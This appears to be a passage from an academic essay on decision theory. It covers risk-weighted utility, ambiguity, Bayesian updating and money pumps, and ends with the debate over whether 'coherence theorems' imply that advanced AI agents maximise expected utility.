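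This raises the problem that Sugden identified for regret, since Savage's agent would also have to rank acts that give "nothing, having turned down a certain half-million" to someone who was never offered the half-million. As with cycles, an observer who can add such feelings freely can explain almost any choice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the usual choices without redescribing them. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she argues that an agent's probabilities and utilities do not settle how much a guaranteed minimum is worth compared with a chance of something better. Each agent has to decide this for itself, and may do so in different ways without being irrational. In her theory, a function *r* represents the decision. If we order the possible consequences from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and let $q_i$ be the probability of getting at least $x_i$, the value of an act is

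$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(q_i)\,\bigl[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\bigr].$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst consequence, which it is sure to get or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. The function increases from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, and if *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. An agent that is cautious about risk might use *r*(*q*) = *q*². With utilities of 0, 100 and 200 for Allais's three prizes, this is the result:

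| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 109 | 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 11 | 0.11² × 100 = 1.21 |
| Gamble 4 | 20 | 0.10² × 200 = 2 |

The cautious agent makes the usual choices, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take Gambles 2 and 4.

The order of the consequences is essential. Pawitan and Lee present Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, as a sum in which a weight *π*(*p*) replaces each probability *p*. This fits the usual choices only if *π*(0.89) + *π*(0.11) is less than 1. But such a sum can favour dominated acts. If *π*(0.5) is 0.45 and utility equals money, an even chance of $100 or $101 is worth 0.45 × 201 = $90.45, which is less than a certain $100. (Kahneman and Tversky had additional rules for such cases.) Under Buchak's formula, the gamble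 is worth at least $100, because the agent counts the guaranteed $100 in full.

An agent that follows Buchak's formula gives every act a single score, so its preferences are complete and transitive. Evidence that an agent ranks its options by a score therefore does not show that it maximises expected utility. Defenders of P2 argue that an agent following Buchak's formula will make plans and later abandon them, but whether it does depends on how its preferences change as it learns.

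### Evidence that doesn't support one probability

Ellsberg's choices raise a different problem, because the agent doesn't know the odds. Formenti describes Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler as arguing that any single probability is somewhat arbitrary when an agent has neither records of how often something happens nor a symmetry between the possibilities. It may then be more rational to admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter than to choose a number for the sake of consistency.

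A defender of Savage can reply that black and yellow are symmetric given what the agent knows, so the agent should give each a probability of one third. Pawitan and Lee reach the same figure by treating every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely. An agent with these beliefs is indifferent between bets on red and black, and between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

Raiffa proposed using a coin to remove the ignorance. Suppose the agent bets on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn contains *b* black balls, the chance of winning is

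$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{b}{90} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{60-b}{90} = \tfrac13,$$

whatever *b* is. This is the same as the chance of drawing red. If the agent considers black and yellow equally good bets, and both worse than red, it must think that tossing a coin between two inferior bets is as good as the better one. Raiffa thought this absurd. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept it, because each bet protects against the weakness of the other, much as owning shares in two rival companies does.

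In 1989 they gave axioms for an agent that has a set *C* of probabilities instead of one. It values an act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

$$\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The agent judges each act by the probability in *C* that gives it the lowest expected utility, not by the act's worst consequence. If *C* contains only one probability, the formula reduces to expected utility. Suppose the agent thinks that the urn contains between 20 and 40 black balls, and that winning has utility 1 and losing 0. The bet on red is worth 30/90 and the bet on black 20/90. "Red or yellow" is worth 50/90, since there may be only 20 yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth 60/90. The agent therefore makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem.

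If *C* includes every possible urn, the agent can be too pessimistic. There might be no black balls, so the agent values a free bet that pays $100 on black at 0 and is indifferent between that bet and no bet. Yet it does care about black balls, because it values a bet on "black or yellow" at 60/90 and a bet on yellow alone at 0. Baccelli and Hartmann note that the worst-case rule never ranks an act below one that is no better in any state, but that it can fail in this way to prefer an act that is better in some states and worse in none.

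Limiting the set to urns with 20 to 40 black balls avoids the problem. Formenti describes another rule, in which the agent considers every probability but adds a penalty *c*(*p*) to the expected utility under those it takes less seriously:

$$\min_{p}\ \Bigl\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(p)\Bigr\}.$$

The possibility that the urn has no black balls then affects the agent's choice only if its penalty is small enough. But the agent's knowledge of the urn doesn't determine the limits of the set or the size of the penalties, so choosing them is as much a matter of personal judgement as choosing a single probability.

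## Learning from evidence: from conditional preference to Bayes' rule

Savage's agent makes one choice, before it learns anything. Most agents choose, learn something and then choose again, so we also need to know how learning changes their preferences. The usual answer is Bayes' rule, also called conditioning. After an agent learns that an event *E* occurred, its new probability for any event *A* is the old probability of *A* and *E* together, divided by the old probability of *E*. The case for this rule depends partly on P2 and partly on assumptions about how an agent's later preferences relate to its earlier ones.

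### Preference given an event

Under P2, an agent's preference between *f* and *g* given *E* is its preference between $f_E h$ and $g_E h$, whichever *h* we choose. For an expected-utility maximiser, $f_E h \succsim g_E h$ means that

$$\sum_{s\in E} P(s)u(f(s)) + \sum_{s\notin E} P(s)u(h(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s\in E} P(s)u(g(s)) + \sum_{s\notin E} P(s)u(h(s)).$$

The terms containing *h* cancel. If *E* is not null, we can divide what remains by *P*(*E*):

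$$\sum_{s\in E} \frac{P(s)}{P(E)}\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s\in E} \frac{P(s)}{P(E)}\,u(g(s)).$$

So the agent's preference given *E* is also an expected-utility preference. The utilities are the same as before, and the probability of an event *A* is

$$P(A\mid E) = \frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose that the cook can put the unbroken egg in water before he decides what to do with it. Rotten eggs tend to float. With invented numbers, his probabilities might be:

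| | Good | Rotten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egg sinks | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| The egg floats | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the egg floats, the probability that it is good is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The expected utilities are then 10 for the bowl, 77 for the saucer and 79 for throwing the egg away. If it sinks, the probability that it is good is about 0.99, and the bowl is best. The cook's best plan is therefore to use the bowl if the egg sinks and throw the egg away if it floats. This plan has an expected utility of 96.9, compared with 93 for using the saucer without a test.

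### What the cook will want later

These are the cook's preferences before the test, between plans that differ only in what he does if the egg floats. Savage's axioms describe preferences at a single time, so they allow him to decide, after seeing the egg float, that it is equally likely to be good or rotten. He would then prefer the saucer (expected utility 85) to throwing the egg away (75) and abandon his plan.

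Two further assumptions rule this out. Let $\succsim^E$ stand for the agent's preferences after it has learned *E*. The first assumption is dynamic consistency, which requires that learning *E* does not change the agent's preference between two plans that differ only on *E*:

$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f_E h \succsim^E g_E h.$$

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) divides a condition of this kind into two parts. The forward-looking part requires the agent to carry out the plan it preferred. The backward-looking part requires that an agent who prefers *f* after learning *E* would have been willing to commit to *f* in advance.

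The second assumption is that branches the agent can no longer reach don't affect its preferences. If *f* and *g* have the same consequences everywhere on *E*, the agent is indifferent between them after learning *E*. Economists who study updating call this consequentialism.

Together, the two assumptions imply Bayes' rule. After learning *E*, the agent is indifferent between $f_E h$ and *f*, and between $g_E h$ and *g*, because they differ only outside *E*. Dynamic consistency therefore gives

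$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f \succsim^E g.$$

The preference after learning *E* is thus the same as the earlier preference given *E*, which is represented by the probabilities *P*(*A* | *E*). Also, *h* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the left-hand side can't depend on it. This independence is P2, the sure-thing principle, so anyone who accepts both assumptions also accepts P2.

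The cook who changes his mind violates dynamic consistency, but another cook might reach the same probability of one half by violating consequentialism. In *Conservative Updating*, Kovach (2021) analyses agents that only partly believe what they learn. Their new probabilities are a weighted average of their old ones and those given by Bayes' rule. With equal weights, a cook who has seen the egg float gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of being good. He also gives a probability of 0.45 to the egg having sunk, so he still cares what his act would yield in that case. Kovach cites several experiments in which people put too much weight on their earlier beliefs.

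Dynamic consistency must be defined strongly enough to include consequentialism for Bayes' rule to be the only dynamically consistent way to update. The rule is often described as the only one, for example in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026). Kovach's definition includes consequentialism, so under it the second cook violates both conditions, whereas under the weaker definition above he violates only consequentialism.

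### Two theorems

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, turns this reasoning into a full theorem. His agent has a separate preference relation for each event it might learn. He assumes dynamic consistency and consequentialism in place of P2, along with conditions similar to Savage's other axioms, and derives both expected utility and Bayes' rule. Savage had sketched the connection, but according to Ghirardato no one had proved it without assuming some probabilities at the start.

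Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton assumed less in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993). They dropped P2 but kept Savage's other axioms, and required the agent's bets to reveal which events it considers more likely, both before and after it learns something. They showed that if such an agent is dynamically consistent, it has a single probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

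Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls shows roughly why. Suppose the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow. If its choice between betting on red and on black now depends only on which it thinks more likely, the choice can't depend on what a yellow ball would have paid. Dynamic consistency then requires the agent to rank "red or yellow" against "black or yellow" as it ranks red against black. This rules out Ellsberg's choices. Allais's remain possible because the argument applies only to bets on a single prize, and an agent with one well-defined probability can still weight risks as Buchak proposes. Epstein and Le Breton's result therefore supports Bayes' rule without supporting expected utility.

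### The bookmaker's argument

Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Paul Teller published another justification, based on bets, in *Conditionalization and Observation* (1973) and credited it to the philosopher David Lewis.

Take the cook who will think the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten if he sees it float. A bookmaker who knows this, but knows nothing about the egg that the cook doesn't, offers him three trades.

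1. Before the test, the cook pays $90 for a ticket. It pays $100 if the egg floats and is rotten, and nothing if the egg floats and is good. If the egg sinks, he gets his $90 back.
2. Also before the test, he pays $4 for a ticket that pays $40 if the egg floats.
3. If the egg floats, he sells the bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the egg is rotten.

The cook considers each trade fair when he makes it. The first ticket is worth 0.09 × $100 + 0.90 × $90 = $90 to him, and the second is worth 0.10 × $40 = $4. By the third trade, he thinks the egg has an even chance of being rotten.

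| | The egg floats | The egg sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first two tickets | −$94 | −$94 |
| Refund on the first ticket | $0 | $90 |
| Payment from the second ticket | $40 | $0 |
| Price of the third ticket | $50 | $0 |
| Total | −$4 | −$4 |

If the egg floats and turns out to be rotten, the cook receives $100 on the first ticket and pays $100 on the third, so the totals don't depend on the egg's condition. He loses $4 whatever happens. If he were instead going to overreact to the test, the bookmaker could take the other side of each trade.

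The argument works only against an agent whose reaction the bookmaker can predict. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that an agent who follows no fixed rule is safe, because the bookmaker doesn't know beforehand which tickets to sell him. A cook who foresees his own change of mind can also refuse the first trade, much as Mr S could refuse to start exchanging contracts.

Avoiding a certain loss is also a weak test of how well someone learns. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) prove that an agent is immune to a certain loss exactly when it applies Bayes' rule to its previous beliefs, even if its model of how the evidence arises is wrong. For example, a cook who wrongly believes that rotten eggs sink could follow the rule perfectly and still keep putting rotten eggs in his omelettes.

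### Evidence that the rule does not cover

The argument assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a known partition, meaning a list from which the agent will learn exactly one. "It floats" and "it sinks" form such a list. Suppose instead that the cook has three eggs, knows that exactly one is rotten, and picks the first. A friend who knows which egg is rotten agrees to name a good one from the other two, choosing at random if both are good. She says the second egg is good.

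The cook has learned not only that the second egg is good, but that his friend *named* it. She would do this half the time if the first egg, his own, were rotten, and always if the third were. The probability that his egg is rotten is therefore (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3) = 1/3, as it was before. If he conditioned only on "the second egg is good", the probability would rise to 1/2. But the friend might have named the third egg instead, and "the second egg is good" and "the third egg is good" can both be true, so they don't form a partition. This is a version of the Monty Hall problem. Someone who doesn't know how the friend chooses what to say can't apply the rule without guessing.

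Sometimes an agent doesn't learn any event for certain. In dim light, the cook may become only 0.7 confident that the egg is floating. Richard Jeffrey proposed taking a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, which gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.011 ≈ 0.63 that the egg is rotten. The cook must get the 0.7 from somewhere other than Bayes' rule.

Null events are a more serious problem, because the formula would divide by zero. An agent is indifferent between all acts given a null event, so its earlier preferences don't determine what to do if the event happens. Savage's axioms give every single state a probability of zero, so an agent that learned exactly which state was true would always learn a null event.

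The rule also doesn't apply to possibilities that an agent has only just thought of. Conditioning can only remove states from the agent's list, not add them. Dietrich notes that Savage's model can't accommodate a change in the agent's concepts of states or outcomes. A planner who has never thought of a tsunami has no preferences about what to do in one, so he has no earlier plan for his later choices to be consistent with.

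### Allais's choices as a decision tree

Allais's gambles show how an agent that violates P2 can come to reject its own plan. The cautious agent from the discussion of Buchak squares the probability of getting at least a given prize, and its utilities for $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 100 and 200. It values Gamble 1, the certain $500,000, at 100 and Gamble 2 at 99.01.

Suppose the agent owns Gamble 2 and can pay $1,000 to exchange it for Gamble 1. If utility rises steadily between the prizes, the fee lowers the agent's utility by at most 0.2 units, so it pays. An official then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, the agent receives its $500,000. If it isn't, the agent can choose between a certain $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. It values the certain prize at 100 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 200 ≈ 165, so it pays another $1,000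 to switch back to Gamble 2.

| Winning ticket | If the agent had kept Gamble 2 | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| 2–11 | $2,500,000 | $2,498,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $499,000 |

The agent has paid to adopt a plan and then paid to abandon it, and its result is dominated. No one has deceived it or told it anything unexpected. An expected-utility maximiser can't do this. Tickets 12 to 100 add the same amount of expected utility to both options in its first comparison, so it ranks the two options for tickets 1 to 11 the same way before and after the announcement.

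Agents that make Ellsberg's choices have the same difficulty, as Siniscalchi (2010) shows in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. Suppose an agent bets on a ball drawn from the urn with 30 red balls. The agent wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise chooses whether to bet on red or black. If it judges each act by its worst expected utility, it plans beforehand to bet on black, since "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it prefers red, because there may be very few black balls.

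### Hammond's derivation

The economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to derive the axioms themselves. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts with an agent's behaviour and makes three assumptions about it:

- The agent has some way of behaving in every finite decision tree.
- At each decision point, the agent behaves as it would if the tree had started there.
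- Which results the agent's behaviour leads to depends only on which results are available, and not on how the tree arranges the choices.

Hammond calls the third assumption consequentialism, but the condition called that in the literature on updating is closer to his second assumption.

The derivation of P2 uses a tree in which the agent receives *h* if *E* doesn't happen and chooses between *f* and *g* if it does. By the second assumption, the agent makes this choice as if the tree had begun there, so *h* can't affect it. By the third, the agent must make the corresponding choice when it picks between $f_E h$ and $g_E h$ all at once. Its preference between those two acts is therefore the same for every *h*.

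A similar argument gives transitivity, which Savage had assumed. Suppose Mr S would take the full professorship if he chose among all three jobs. We can split the same choice into two steps. He first decides whether to become an associate professor, and if he declines, he chooses between the full and assistant professorships. He would then take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full one. So he can't end up as a full professor, which contradicts the third assumption. We can rule out each of the other jobs in the same way.

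This argument is stronger than the money pump in that it does not depend on anybody exploiting the agent, but it does not establish all of Savage's theory. Hammond describes an agent for whom a gain counts twice as much in one state as in another, while a loss counts half as much. If a bet gives a gain in one state and nothing in the other, the agent prefers to have the gain in the first state. If a bet gives a loss in one state and nothing in the other, it prefers to have the loss in the first state, which puts the better result in the second. This agent satisfies the three assumptions but violates P4, so its bets do not reveal which state it thinks more likely.

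The assumptions also imply too much if we apply them to branches with a probability of zero. Hammond shows that the agent must then be indifferent between everything. If it is certain to receive *h* whatever it chooses on such a branch, all its options there lead to the same result. By the third assumption, it must be indifferent between them, and by the second, it must still be indifferent when it faces them on their own. Hammond's usual remedy is to remove such branches from the tree.

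Tallon and Vergnaud find that Hammond's argument no longer implies the full sure-thing principle (P2) when it assumes a weaker form of dynamic consistency. How much of the principle we can derive therefore depends on how much consistency we require of the agent over time.

### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen's resolute agent would keep the certain $500,000 after the announcement, because that was its plan when it paid the first fee. It ends up with Gamble 1 less $1,000, which isn't dominated. It rejects Hammond's second assumption, since it would take the gamble if it faced the same choice with no history.

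Hammond answers that if a resolution matters to the agent, then whether the agent keeps it should be part of the consequence. "$500,000, having kept my plan" is then different from "$500,000", so the agent faces different choices in the two trees. He accepts that we can make his third assumption true of any behaviour by adding enough to the consequences, and would rather argue about which consequences are relevant. I think this answer weakens his argument more than he allows. If we describe consequences this way, we can no longer infer how the agent should behave after making a plan from how it behaves with no history, and his argument against Allais's choices relied on that inference.

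Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also rejects the second assumption, but his agent needs no willpower, because it still cares about the risks it has run. In Machina's example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, the loser argues that she should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to the winner. She sensibly refuses, because both children have already had a fair chance. Similarly, Machina's version of the cautious agent takes into account that it could have drawn one of the other 89 tickets, and still prefers the certain $500,000.

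Both replies preserve dynamic consistency by giving up the condition that unreachable branches don't matter. But then it is hard to know how far back to look. Hammond raises this problem for an agent that has to remember the options it has passed over. There may always have been earlier options, so the tree in front of us may be only part of a larger one. If an agent's choice depends on every risk it has ever run, we can't predict that choice from its current options.

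### Foreseeing the switch

A sophisticated agent accepts that it will change its mind and plans accordingly. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described this as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Hammond illustrates it with Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer towards the rocks. A naive captain tries to sail past and is wrecked, while a sophisticated one with no way to restrain himself takes another route. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot change course when he hears the song.

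In the tree with the two fees, the sophisticated agent foresees that it will change back, so it never pays the first fee and loses nothing. Siniscalchi describes a tree in which it does worse. In a version with the same prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, the agent can sign a contract before the draw that pays $490,000 on tickets 1 to 11 and $500,000 on the others. If it doesn't sign, it receives $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100, and on tickets 1 to 11 it chooses between a certain $500,000 and the gamble. It knows that it would take the gamble, so not signing is worth 99.01. The contract is worth 98 + 0.89² × 2 ≈ 99.6, so the agent signs. It knows that declining the contract and then taking the certain $500,000 would be better on eleven tickets and equally good on the rest, but it accepts the dominated result because it can't rely on itself to turn down the gamble.

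This agent keeps Hammond's second assumption and rejects the third. If it could settle everything in one choice, it would choose the certain $500,000, so what it gets depends on how the decision tree is arranged. In the terms of the updating literature, it gives up dynamic consistency and keeps consequentialism.

It may also refuse free information. If the agent has to decide about tickets 1 to 11 before the announcement, it takes the certain $500,000 and values its position at 100. If it hears the announcement first, it will take the gamble, which it values at only 99.01 beforehand. It would therefore pay a small amount to decide without hearing the announcement. The cook, by contrast, expects to gain 3.9 units of utility from putting the egg in water. An expected-utility maximiser that follows Bayes' rule never expects free information to make it worse off, because it can always act as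 if it had learned nothing.

Siniscalchi does not regard the refusal as a paradox. He shows how to define sophistication as a condition on an agent's initial preferences among trees, whether or not those preferences satisfy P2. An observer who knew these preferences could therefore predict the agent's later choices. If an agent turns down free information, or pays to remove one of its own options, that is some evidence that it does not maximise expected utility, although an agent like Odysseus, whose tastes are about to change, may do the same.

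## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

An agent with cyclic preferences may pay to end up where it started, and an agent that makes Allais's choices may pay to adopt a plan and then pay again to drop it. People who make the coherence argument generalise from such cases. They claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to throw away something it wants, and conclude that a capable agent will maximise expected utility. They mostly want to predict how very advanced artificial intelligence would behave.

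The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to make the argument, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by assuming that a system avoids "vulnerabilities", meaning preferences that cause it to lose resources without any benefit. In one of his examples, a person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes time taking taxis in a circle between the three cities.

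Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a fuller version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. Training nurses costs $10,000 and saves 100 lives on average, while a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one. If the administrator doesn't spend money on lives at a consistent price, he could move money from one use to another and save more people. An observer can therefore treat him as if he had put a price on a life, even if he would be horrified to think of one. (The price may be only approximate, because some options are too large for the budget.)

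The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice trades fruit.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. No single exchange rate fits her trades, since she first treats an orange as worth at least four apples and later as worth at most two. Yudkowsky concludes that if no consistent set of values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have had more of one thing without less of another.

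The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

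Thornley's objection is that there are no such theorems.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for the first premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Does it concern dominated choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries that satisfy four axioms maximise expected utility | No |
| Savage | The same for acts, with probabilities derived from preferences | No |
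| Bolker and Jeffrey | A similar result in a different framework | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch books | Agents with incoherent beliefs will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Yes, but it restricts only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | Every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

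Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence is the counterpart of P2 for known probabilities. An agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the two gambles are otherwise identical. Continuity rules out prizes so good or bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's proves that an agent loses anything by violating the axioms, and Savage's axioms even permit some dominated choices.

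Dutch books do involve a loss. Yudkowsky describes someone who thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He values a bet that pays 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he exchanges an apple for it and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. But an agent can avoid this mistake and still not maximise expected utility. The cautious agent that makes Allais's choices has coherent probabilities but doesn't weight utilities by them in the usual way.

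### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says the real argument behind his examples is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The theorem concerns policies, which specify an act for each observation the agent might make. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When there are finitely many states, observations and acts, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

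Suppose the cook has no saucer, so he can only break the sixth egg into the bowl or throw it away. He first puts it in water. To keep the arithmetic simple, nine tenths of good eggs sink and nine tenths of rotten ones float. With two states, two observations and two acts, he has four policies. This is what each yields on average, using his earlier utilities:

| Policy | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
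|---|---|---|
| Always use the bowl | 100 | 0 |
| Bowl if it sinks, throw away if it floats | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Throw away if it sinks, bowl if it floats | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73 | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 |
| Always throw it away | 70 | 80 |

Using only the eggs that float is dominated by using only the eggs that sink, which is better in both states. The remaining policies are undominated, and each is best for some probability *p* that the egg is good. The cook should always throw the egg away if *p* is below 8/35, or about 0.23, and always use the bowl if *p* is above 0.96. Between those values, he should use the egg only if it sinks.

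The general proof is geometric. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average utilities in the two states. The cook can also reach any point in the parallelogram with these four corners by choosing between policies at random. If a policy is undominated, a straight line through its point separates the parallelogram from all the better points, and the slope of that line gives the probabilities.

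But the table already contains utilities, and the theorem adds only a probability for each state. The agent must be able to score every consequence. It must also judge a policy within each state by its average score, and Buchak's agent does not judge policies that way. Thornley concentrates on completeness. If an agent can't compare two consequences, we can't give each of them a number. Without numbers, we have no points to plot and therefore no line whose slope could give a probability.

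The premise can fail in an infinite problem even if the agent can compare all the outcomes. In a game from *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), a player may pass and get 0, or name a whole number. She gets −1 if her number matches a hidden number and +1 if it doesn't. Passing is undominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But passing doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. She must think some numbers extremely unlikely to be the hidden one, and naming a sufficiently unlikely number has higher expected utility than passing, however bad it would be to lose.

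The post suggests that, by the complete class theorem, the premise holds for games decided by the first move. This presumably requires finitely many options, because a player could also name a number in a single move. If there were only a thousand numbers, all equally likely, passing would maximise expected utility for someone who considered losing at least 999 times as bad as winning is good. The counterexample therefore matters less than the completeness assumption for an agent with limited options.

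### The dispute about the word

Many readers objected to Thornley's title, "There are no coherence theorems". Some use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent which follows certain principles has a certain property, and that includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A commenter compared Thornley to someone who denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that people can use the label as they like, but that coherence theorems in this broad sense don't imply that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losses, so the argument still fails.

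A better reply is that combining theorems with money pumps can succeed where using either alone fails. One commenter proposed using pumps to establish transitivity and completeness, and then applying the complete class theorem. Thornley replied that the usual pump against cycles doesn't establish transitivity, because preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. He also denied that any pump establishes completeness.

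Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a money pump for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But Thornley points out that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences. Omohundro's earlier derivation overlooked completeness. The argument therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated results.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

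Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album that she lost years ago, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning that an agent prefers neither of two options and some small improvements to one of them don't change that.

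Completeness rules out gaps. An agent can violate it and still always choose something in the end. The collector can take the album without thinking it at least as good as the egg, just as she could pick one by tossing a coin.

According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage recognised how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and chose "is not preferred to" as his basic relation. This relation is complete for anyone who never prefers both A to B and B to A. The collector therefore satisfies completeness but violates transitivity, like Jane in Sugden's example.

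A person may fail to compare two things because their properties are obscure or because comparing them would take too long. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) treat completeness as a hypothesis that data can refute. They give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single one, so some options may not be comparable. They show that, with a suitable outside variable, even aggregate data can reject the hypothesis that every consumer has complete preferences, and they apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

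Incomplete preferences can still have structure. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) removes completeness from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's version of Savage's theory. The remaining axioms produce a set of expected utilities rather than one, and a stronger axiom about utilities that don't vary with the state turns this into a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. An agent with these preferences prefers one act to another only when every member of the set ranks it higher. The collector might have one utility function that ranks the egg far above the album and another that ranks it far below, but both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone.

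### From the egg to the album and back

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a bill for one dollar. The collector prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. She owns A and knows that she can exchange it for B and then exchange B for A−. Her preferences allow her to make both exchanges. If she does, she loses a dollar for nothing.

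But her preferences don't require her to make either exchange. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the collector trades A for B, she turns down A, so under this policy she then refuses A− and keeps the album.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can work out what she would do later. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. Taking C would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and she would not have turned A down, because she would have foreseen that both later options were worse. A similar argument covers longer sequences.

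To escape the money pump against cyclic preferences, Mr S had to turn down a job he preferred, which took resolve. The collector needs no resolve to refuse A−, because the collector doesn't prefer it to B.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump in which the agent's preferences do force it to lose. He assumes, as in his pump against cycles, that only what the agent can still obtain matters. The collector no longer has A and doesn't prefer B to A−, so the second exchange can't be irrational. But making both exchanges is irrational, and Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so the first exchange must be irrational. He concludes that an agent should always take A rather than move to a choice between B and A−, and he uses this rule to construct the new pump.

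Thornley replies that a prediction about advanced agents requires a different assumption than a theory of rationality does. We would have to assume that these agents *will* ignore options they have turned down, and an agent that follows his policy doesn't. Gustafsson's rule seems too cautious even as advice. A commenter gives the example of someone who can't rank an apple against a banana, and who can either take a banana now or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. She has no reason to avoid the later choice, because she can take the apple then.

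The policy needs a qualification when the agent doesn't know how its choices will turn out. Suppose it turns down a lottery ticket for a better one, which then loses. If someone offers to swap a slightly worse version of the first ticket for the losing one, the agent should accept. Thornley therefore restricts the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since it turned the option down.

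### The gain from closing a gap

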